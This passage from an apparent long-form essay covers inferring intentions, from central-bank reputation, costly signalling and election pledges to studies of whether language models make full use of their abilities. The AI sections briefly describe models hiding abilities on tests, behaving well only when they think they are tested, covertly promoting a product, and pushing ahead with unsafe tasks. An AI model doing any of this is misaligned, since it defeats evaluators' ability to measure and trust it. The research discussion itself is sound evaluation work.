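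Caravello and colleagues measured this kind of reputation by comparing professional forecasts made at the same date. If forecasters think the bank is tough, those who expect more inflation should also expect lower output, because they expect the bank to fight the inflation. The more negative the slope of this relationship, the tougher the reputation. In US forecasts from 1992 to 2024, the slope varied considerably. It was −0.25 in January 2010, for example, and 0.39 in January 2015. Its correlation with long-run inflation expectations was only 0.05, so it seems to capture something different from belief in the inflation target. In data up to 2019, news of higher oil prices raised expected inflation less when the Fed's reputation was tougher, and unexpectedly tight policy made that reputation tougher.

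The simplest version of the theory allows only negative slopes, so the positive slope in 2015 must partly reflect something else, such as disagreement about demand. The measure also assumes that forecasters believe the bank is not trying to build a reputation. If they suspect it is, the slope still contains information about their beliefs, but it no longer directly measures the priority they think the bank gives to inflation.

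## How governments and voters judge political intentions

Anyone can compare a central bank's published results with its inflation target, but a state that promises peace can keep its promise for years while waiting for a good moment to attack. Its rivals have to judge its intentions by what it says, what it does and what weapons it has.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose a government wants to know whether its neighbor is peaceful or expansionist, and the neighbor declares that it wants no more territory. A peaceful state would say this, but so would an expansionist one that wanted to keep its victims from arming. The declaration is equally likely in both cases, so it shouldn't change the government's opinion. Game theorists call statements that require no sacrifice cheap talk. A costly signal, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, is more informative. If 80% of peaceful states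 in the neighbor's position would withdraw and only 10% of expansionist ones would, a withdrawal multiplies the odds that the neighbor is peaceful by 8.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilization. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. For example, a leader who publicly vows to defend a province will anger voters by abandoning it. *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war in defense of its interests around the world.

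In a hypothetical dispute, a state can keep a province by fighting a war, but it would lose 5 points by doing so. A resolved state values the province at 10 points, so it would fight. An unresolved state values it at 2 and would rather give it up. A state can signal resolve by mobilizing or by making a public vow. It loses 3 points if it mobilizes, and 4 points if its leader makes a vow and then breaks it.

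| | Resolved state | Unresolved state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and lose the province | 0 | 0 |
| Mobilize, and the rival gives way | 7 | −1 |
| Make a vow, and the rival gives way | 10 | 2 |
| Make a vow, and the rival attacks | 5 | −3 |

The unresolved state won't mobilize, because mobilizing would leave it worse off even if the rival gave way at once. If it made the vow and the rival attacked, it would fight, because breaking the vow would leave it 4 worse off and fighting only 3. With an even chance of attack, the vow is worth −0.5 to the unresolved state and 7.5 to the resolved one, so only the resolved state makes it. If breaking the vow left the unresolved state 1 worse off instead of 4, it could gain by bluffing.

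In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, whichever signal they use. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Mobilizing shows that the state already valued the province highly. But a vow gives the state a new reason to fight, so a state that fights after making one may be fighting for the province or only to spare its leader the embarrassment of backing down.

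### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out how governments actually judge their adversaries. The study covers American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. It compares three theses:

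- The behavior thesis holds that observers look for costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms control treaty.
- The capabilities thesis holds that they look at the size of the adversary's forces and whether those forces are growing.
- The selective attention thesis, which is Yarhi-Milo's own, holds that leaders notice what fits their existing beliefs and what is vivid, especially their impressions from meetings. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know most about, which is usually weapons.

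President Jimmy Carter and two of his senior officials had access to the same evidence about Soviet intentions but reached different conclusions. Carter and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance at first thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic at worst, meaning that it would take easy gains but had no plan to expand. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was more suspicious from the start.

| Soviet action | Brzezinski | Carter | Vance |
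|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention in Ethiopia, 1978 | Part of a larger design | Opportunism, but with growing distrust | Opportunism |
| Army brigade in Cuba, 1979 | A sign of expansion | Unpersuaded | Unpersuaded |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Expansion | Expansion | Mainly defensive |

The brigade turned out to have been in Cuba since 1962. The Soviet Union was also building up its nuclear forces throughout these years, but none of the three cited the buildup to explain their view of Soviet intentions. In early 1978, Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention military strength.

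Carter said that the invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else had during his presidency. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to emotion. Carter believed that he had built a rapport with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at a summit six months earlier, and took Brezhnev's claim that the Afghan government had asked for the troops as an insult to his intelligence. But Carter also pointed out that sending a large army into a nonaligned country was a radical break with Soviet policy since the Second World War. Someone weighing costly signals unemotionally might have said the same, so the case doesn't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

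Vance's refusal to change his mind does not prove that he was biased, either. As with the mouse and the cheese, two observers who start with different beliefs should both respond to the same evidence but may still disagree afterwards. However, someone who thought that both kinds of state would have invaded to protect a friendly government on their border had no reason to change their mind, and Vance seems to have thought something like this. The disagreement was partly about how Soviet leaders turned goals into actions, which is the planner problem from inverse reinforcement learning.

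American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions too, but they all inferred them from Soviet military strength. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was confident in its forces expected it to become more aggressive, while those that thought it weaker expected more moderation. George Tenet, a later head of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". The method was also somewhat circular, because the agencies relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer intentions.

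In the other two cases, leaders gave a lot of weight to statements that an insincere adversary could easily have made. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain abandoned this view only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March. Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. Reagan also responded to major concessions, including the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. He was impressed by a minor one too, when people on a list he had given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his view of Soviet intentions, even after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet goals until mid-1989.

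Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. He relied heavily on German speeches, broadcasts and writings. Such statements are also easy to make whatever a state intends, but hostile ones can still be informative because a state that only wants peace has little reason to announce that it wants more land.

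In 1937, Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the treaty limiting the size of its navy. The test he set in advance was too easy to pass, because Germany could keep its navy small while conquering its neighbors by land.

Military readiness was not a reliable guide either, because estimates based on it differed by more than two years. In April 1938, the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

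Yarhi-Milo finds strong support for selective attention, moderate support for the behavior thesis among leaders, and support for the capabilities thesis mainly among intelligence agencies. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because other governments' records are too sparse. The selective attention thesis is also hard to refute, because it predicts that hawks will be slower than doves to see an adversary as peaceful but doesn't predict when either group will change its mind.

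Yarhi-Milo does not assess whether the observers were right, explaining that this would first require establishing what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. The study is therefore evidence of which signals people notice, but it does not show which ones they should trust.

### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

The political scientist Rosato argues in a 2014 article and a later book that governments cannot judge each other's intentions with confidence. According to *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief on his argument, this uncertainty drives great powers to strengthen their forces and alliances, which leads their rivals to do the same. Rosato's book disputes several supposed examples of trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, France and Germany in the early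 interwar period, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argues that in each case the two sides mistrusted each other and kept competing for advantage.

At the end of the Cold War, Reagan trusted Gorbachev, but Weinberger and the intelligence agencies did not. This suggests that whether one government trusts another depends on which officials are considered.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Three of them had already written about evidence that could reveal a state's intentions. Glaser had argued that a military buildup can convince others that a state is more dangerous than they thought, and that treaties limiting offensive weapons can reassure them if they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Kydd had developed the theory of costly reassurance, in which a state takes steps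 that an aggressor would find too risky. Haas had studied domestic reform and found that most American leaders believed in Gorbachev's liberalism only once he proposed major democratic institutions.

Haas's finding shows that evidence can change leaders' minds, but Rosato could accept this and still say that their confidence was unjustified. The disagreement is partly about how much confidence a state needs. Suppose a state loses 5 units by arming against a peaceful neighbor and 100 by failing to arm against an expansionist one. It should then arm unless the chance that its neighbor is expansionist is below about 5%. If it starts at 50% and sees the withdrawal that multiplies the odds of peacefulness by 8, the chance falls to 11%, so it should still arm even though the signal was informative. A second, independent signal of the same strength would lower the chance to 1.5%, and the state would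 no longer need to arm.

Rosato's conclusion therefore follows if strong signals are rare or if they tend to share a cause. An economic crisis, for example, might lead even an expansionist state to both withdraw its troops and cut its forces. Intentions can also change with a new leader, so old signals lose some of their value.

### How often parties keep their promises

Election pledges are easier to check than promises of peace, because parties publish them and researchers can look up what happened. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more respondents disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their promises.

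In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) tracked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. The researchers counted only testable commitments, so they included promises to cut a particular tax but not promises to show "respect for families". Seven of them independently rated the same 40 pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled, and any two agreed 93% of the time on average.

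An earlier version, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and gives more detailed figures.

| Pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| All governing parties | 59% |
| UK governing parties, alone with a majority | 86% |
| Swedish governing party, alone without a majority | 87% |
| Swedish governing parties, majority coalition | 68% |
| German opposition parties | 45% |
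| Governing parties' pledges to keep things as they were | 89% |

These figures do not measure how hard the parties tried. Nearly half of German opposition parties' pledges came true even though those parties did not control the government, because governing parties had made similar promises or the policies were popular anyway. A pledge to change nothing may need no effort, and excluding such pledges lowers the rate for governing parties from 59% to 56%.

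Parties also make promises they don't expect to keep. US Republicans have regularly pledged in their platforms to pass a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. Thomson and colleagues suggest that parties use such pledges to show commitment to key supporters or to leave room for bargaining. If so, the pledge is partly for show, although the party may sincerely want the policy.

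### Telling inability from lack of intent

A party that breaks a promise may never have meant it, or may have been unable to keep it. Coalitions help separate these explanations because they limit what a party can do without making it less sincere. After adjusting for economic growth, time in office and other factors, Thomson and colleagues found that the odds of a pledge being fulfilled were 66% lower in majority coalitions and 72% lower in minority coalitions than in single-party majority governments. A pledge with an 80% chance of being fulfilled under a single-party majority government would have a 58% chance in a majority coalition.

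Governing alone without a majority in parliament did not significantly reduce pledge fulfillment, so the main obstacle seems to be sharing the government with another party. Within coalitions, a party's pledges were more likely to be fulfilled if it held the prime minister's post or if a partner had made the same promise. Controlling the relevant ministry made no significant difference.

If parties that expected to share power made more modest promises, coalitions would look better at keeping them, so the true effect of sharing power may be even larger than this comparison suggests. The gap might also reflect differences between countries, since coalitions are more common in some than in others. It remained when Thomson and colleagues compared governments within the same country, but it was no longer statistically significant once they also adjusted for the prime minister's party and several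 other factors.

Parties' ability to keep their promises also depends on money. The University of Limerick's *New study on the fulfilment of election pledges* describes an analysis of over 800 pledges by the parties in an Irish coalition. A large budget surplus let them keep many more promises than previous governments had, and avoid the usual compromises. Irish politicians probably had not become much more sincere at the same time.

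An observer can use these differences to decide how much a broken promise should count against a party. Suppose a sincere party keeps 80% of its pledges when it governs alone and 58% in a coalition, while an insincere one keeps 30% in either case because some of its promises are popular or easy to keep. A broken pledge then divides the odds that the party is sincere by 3.5 if it governs alone, but by only 1.7 in a coalition. A broken promise is the strongest evidence of insincerity when the party leads the government, its partners made the same promise, and there is plenty of money.

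International constraints can provide a similar excuse. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, analyze over 7,000 promises and find that governments keep fewer of them when their economies are more open to the world. One of their examples is the British Conservatives' promise to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". Net migration was over 330,000 by 2015, and the government blamed factors such as the free movement of people within the European Union. An observer who doubted this excuse could look at migration from outside the Union, which the government had more control over.

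### Whether voters make allowances

Voters' general opinion of politicians is a poor guide to how many promises politicians keep. A German coalition fully carried out 64% of the 188 promises in its 2013 agreement and partly carried out another 15%, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a research foundation. The next coalition also did most of what it had promised, yet Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Promises kept* reports that only 22% of people believed that governments keep all or a large part of their coalition promises. But Thomson and colleagues report that people can often tell accurately whether a specific promise was kept.

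Voters also make some allowance for obstacles. In *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*, Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues (2025) asked 2,269 people in Finland and 1,359 in Germany to imagine a party that had entered a coalition and failed to keep a promise. Each person read six such stories and rated each failure from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). The average rating was 4.7 in Finland and 4.1 in Germany.

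People in both countries were more forgiving if the coalition partners had disagreed about the promise, if the party did not lead the government, or if the coalition agreement had left the promise out. Disagreement between the partners raised the acceptability rating by about 1.1 points in Finland but only about 0.1 in Germany. People's own opinions of the policy mattered more. Those who supported it rated the failure about 2.2 points lower in Finland, and 0.9 points lower in Germany, than those who opposed it. These ratings measured how acceptable people found the failure, and voters may forgive a party for dropping a policy they dislike without believing that it ever tried to keep the promise.

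Real voters may be less forgiving. In 69 elections across 14 Western democracies, Thomson and Schneider found that governing parties that broke more of their promises tended to lose votes, and that the losses were larger in more open economies, where promises are harder to keep. In their survey experiment in the United States, respondents punished politicians less for acting against the respondents' wishes if the original promise had been vague. This gives parties a reason to avoid clear promises, and their election programs have become vaguer as their economies have opened up. Vague promises also give observers less to test a party's behavior against.

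## Experiments on whether language models try

A language model that does a task badly may have lacked the skill, just as a political party that breaks a promise may have been unable to keep it. Researchers have an advantage over voters because they can find out what a model can do before they judge whether it tried. They can test it on each part of the task separately, as often as they like.

### Effort adjusted for ability

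Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully an agent uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its instructions:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score).

The full-use score is what the agent should achieve if it fully used the abilities it has shown. An agent that reaches this score gets 1, and one that does no better than random actions gets 0. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities.

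Suppose the task is to stack the two tallest of four blocks, and two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average. One model measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random stacking out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.67. Another model measures so badly that it could average at most 16 cm. If it does average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 1, although its towers are lower than the first model's. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which doesn't account for ability, would probably rank the first model higher.

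Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by 10% of the block's height. The instructions explained this and said that repeated measurements would help. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by 0.3 cm.

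| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
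| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find the full-use score for the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation 10,000 times for each setting, each time adding similar errors to the real heights, choosing the two blocks that looked tallest, and recording the real height of that tower. They found the scores for the other tasks in a similar way, but with more abilities to combine.

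Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

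GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task. When building came at the end of a longer task, they did no better than the other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built about as well in both settings, so they scored close to 1 on that task even though neither did it perfectly. Language models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, but Everitt and colleagues found that this did not explain the drop in measuring performance.

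The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. These rankings suggest that the measure captures a lasting trait of a model rather than a quirk of one task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when its instructions told it to "really go for it" and worse when they said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its full-use score.

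The method depends on the separate tests showing what the model can really do. A model that measures and stacks well might still fail to use measuring to help with stacking because it plans badly, and the method would then mistake bad planning for a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model could also deliberately measure badly on the separate tests. If it then built towers only as well as those results predicted, its goal-directedness would be 1, so the method can't detect an agent that hides the same ability everywhere.

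A model with a low result may still be pursuing another goal. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and taking ten more measurements would conflict with that. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh a task against other goals, such as saving energy. A low result makes lack of ability a less likely explanation and leaves another goal as a strong candidate.

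### Whether newer models try harder

Nobody seems to have repeated the block tasks with newer models, and the tasks may be too easy to be worth repeating. *GDM paper*, a short review of the work, points out that the two best models already scored over 95%. It adds that the method needs tasks whose overall score can be calculated from scores on their parts, and few real tasks are like that.

Several studies do find agents gathering too little information on harder tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to hand work to either of two others, one of which was better. The upper confidence bound strategy, which always picks the option with the highest plausible payoff, mostly settled on the better one. The language models committed to one within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find an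 item that someone had referred to in conversation. The stronger models' failures were 70–92% due to never coming across the right item. When they did come across it, they chose it in 87–91% of cases. Several agents found little more after their first few searches, while Gemini 3 Flash kept going and had found the item in 75% of cases by its tenth step.

Research agents show similar behavior. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that coding agents often left processors idle and ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them together. As the work went on, they stopped trying new ideas and kept adjusting the settings of whatever had worked. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers, after seeing this in trial runs, had told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring.

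None of these studies measured the agents' abilities separately, so they don't establish that the agents could have done better by trying harder. Knowing when to keep looking is a skill, and the agents may have lacked it. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Code repeatedly treated a long-established way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough, which looks more like poor judgment than low effort. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that developers usually train agents to complete a task in as few steps as possible. An agent that stops searching early may be doing what its training rewarded.

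Agents can also pursue a task when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-using agents tasks that were unsafe, impossible or unclear, and counted how often they went ahead anyway. On average, the agents showed an intention to go ahead in about 81% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, showed this intention at least as often as average but completed only 21% and 18% of the tasks. An observer who looked only at completed tasks would have mistaken their lack of ability for caution.

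### Looking inside a maze-solver

A task score can't distinguish an agent that doesn't care where the goal is from one that is wrong about where it is. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by examining GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as the model moved around their grids.

The experiments first tested the model's behavior. The model chose a best move every time on open grids and 67% of the time on grids with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't change its performance, which counts against simple rival goals. A model whose only goal was to move right, for example, would have done worse whenever rotation put the goal square on its left.

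The useless key, which the model picked up in 17% of runs, is harder to explain. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, about 97% of its moves were the best available, and 75% of the wrong ones went toward the key. That is only weak evidence that the key attracted the model, because random mistakes can also lead toward it. For example, if the goal is straight up and the key is down and to the right, two of the three wrong moves (down and right) lead closer to the key, so random mistakes would go toward it 67% of the time.

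Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Picking it up didn't require a detour, so this test could reveal an attraction too weak to cause one. The model reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs that difference could be chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games in its training text to associate keys with progress, and that its instructions didn't fully override this.

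The classifiers recovered the model's map of a grid from its activity just before it started reasoning. The better kind identified a square's contents correctly about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it recovered the walls less accurately.

They then worked out which moves would have been best if this blurry decoded map had been the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. It looks as though many of the model's mistakes came from a bad map, and that it was heading for the goal's position on that map.

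That figure probably overstates the case, because any wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. About 87% of the model's moves were best on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map, so the classifiers can't have recovered exactly what the model was acting on. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as a good one.

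After the model reasoned, the classifiers' accuracy about the grid fell from 75% to 60%, while another classifier's accuracy about the model's next move rose from 42% to 66%, where guessing would give 25%. Before reasoning, this second kind of classifier also predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The model seems to start with a rough map and plan and turn them into a specific next step.

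The model may not use the map to make its choices, even though classifiers can read the map from its activity. When Arghal and colleagues altered that activity as if the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. Altering a single layer at the places where the classifiers had read the map had no effect.

### Consistent and scattered errors

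A model that fails because it has another goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. An incoherent one should fail in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask which kind of failure dominates. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

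Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and error is measured by squared distance. A model that always answers B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0), which is a squared distance of 2 from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), and its variance is zero. The table compares it with three other models.

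| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues base their main results on a version that uses the probabilities the models gave each option. They report that the squared version leads to the same conclusions. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

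In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the share of error due to variance was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This might be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts disagreed with each other much more.

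Model size had no consistent effect on how scattered the errors were. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less scattered on easy questions and slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

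Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. For the model in the third row, averaging ten attempts at a time would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.067 and its share of the error from 67% to 17%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, using averages of up to 32 answers. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the actions it has already taken.

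The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Its summary for a general audience gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What scattered errors can rule out

The first row of the table shows the main difficulty with this conclusion. A model that always answers B may want people to believe B, or may sincerely think B is correct. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that bias from lack of ability is different from bias from a wrong inclination. The small networks that imitated a procedure were biased because they were too small to follow it, and nobody would say they wanted a different result. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question also makes perfectly consistent errors.

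Consistent error is weak evidence of another goal unless the observer knows that the model could have answered correctly. Everitt and colleagues' method could help establish this. If a model answers a question correctly on its own but gives the same wrong answer whenever that answer would please the user, ignorance is a poor explanation for the error.

Scattered error seems more informative. An agent that is good at achieving things but has the wrong objective has no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be alike. If powerful models failed in scattered ways, that would be evidence that they are not this kind of agent. One commenter on RobertM's post defended the research on these grounds, but thought the existing results were extremely weak evidence about future systems.

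Another commenter replied that choosing at random is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and the uncommitted policymaker in Barro's model inflates at random near the end because a predictable policymaker would do worse. Comparing repeated attempts would make both look incoherent, though each has a clear goal.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. That model is wrong only one time in ten, and its wrong answer is always the same, yet 90% of its error counts as variance. In general, if a model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the share from variance is exactly p in the squared version. A model that secretly promoted one company's product in a tenth of its answers would therefore look very incoherent. An observer can avoid this misjudgment by looking only at the wrong answers. In the last row they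 are all B, while in the third row they are spread over three options.

RobertM argues that if bias and variance are both tiny, it matters little which is larger, and that a high share of error from variance does not show that a model will never work against people's interests. One of the paper's authors replied that mostly scattered errors would still be better, because bad behavior would be less likely to add up over time or across copies of a model. The author also argued that the measure covers deceptive agents, since an agent that consistently brings about an unwanted outcome has high bias. That is true if the unwanted outcome occurs during the test. But an agent that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it may make no errors that reveal its goal, and its ordinary mistakes will look harmlessly scattered.

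Critics also doubt that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. One commenter thought the result trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common at the same rate. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer attempts would then differ more because of the question, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

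Every version of the measure needs a correct answer to compare with, which is why Hägele and colleagues used exam questions and programming tests. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about questions for which no correct answer is available, as in much of medicine and finance. A model's answers to these could slowly drift away from the truth and still agree with each other. The drift would show up as bias if the correct answer were known, but without it an observer could measure only the agreement, which would look reassuring.

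After these criticisms, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to clarify that they had measured one kind of incoherence, the inconsistency of errors between attempts. They still describe the link between this inconsistency and longer reasoning as their most robust finding. This finding is a reason to run a test many times before inferring a goal from a failure, because a single transcript of strange behavior may show an action that the model would rarely repeat.

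### What models say and what they choose

Researchers can also check whether a model's choices follow the general principles it states. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then gave them concrete stories that involved the same principles. They measured the gap between how often a model favored a principle in the general questions and how often it did so in the stories. A model that chose a principle in nine of ten general questions but in only half the stories would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

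In one test, GPT-4.1 said that people choosing a partner care more about looks than about money. Choosing as Peter, an attractive man, it picked the better-looking woman over the one who earned more. Choosing as Kate, an equally attractive woman with the same income, it picked the man who earned more. It explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and long-term stability and never mentioned that only the sex of the characters had changed. So a model's own explanation is poor evidence of why it made a choice.

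Some of these gaps are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. The question about looks and money is about what people do, not what the model prefers. In another example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and would steer a car into one person to save five, but not into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning the principle, but the model had agreed only to trade one life for five, and many people would draw a line somewhere between one and five.

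Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though it was told to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) investigated how much neutral answers matter. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served some values at the expense of others. They ranked the values for each model once from each test and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

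In some versions, the models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Where models could answer neutrally | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the general comparisons only | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

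The same model can therefore seem to ignore its principles or to follow them fairly well, depending on whether it is allowed to decline to answer. A model that has to choose between privacy and creativity will name one even if it has no view, so there is no reason to expect its choices in dilemmas to match that answer. Letting it decline leaves only the comparisons where it has a firm opinion. When allowed to decline, the models did so for 48% to 100% of the general comparisons.

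Many of the models answered "it depends" to nearly every dilemma, which may be the right answer to a hard one. They made too few other choices for a reliable ranking of 16 values, so the low correlations in the last row don't mean that the models were being hypocritical.

The format also affects whether more capable models appear to have a smaller gap. Among 16 models with a known capability rating, capability and agreement had a correlation of 0.58 when only the general comparisons allowed neutral answers. The other two versions showed no significant relationship.

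Mahajan and colleagues then put a model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. If the gap arose because the model failed to recall its principles at the right moment, this reminder should have closed it. The reminder made a few models slightly more consistent but many others less consistent, including all the Claude models.

### When models have to act on their choices

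An answer to a dilemma is only a statement of what one would do. Economists usually have people receive what they choose, as the children did when they took home their snacks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They favored tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when free to write anything. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even if those answers would help the person asking.

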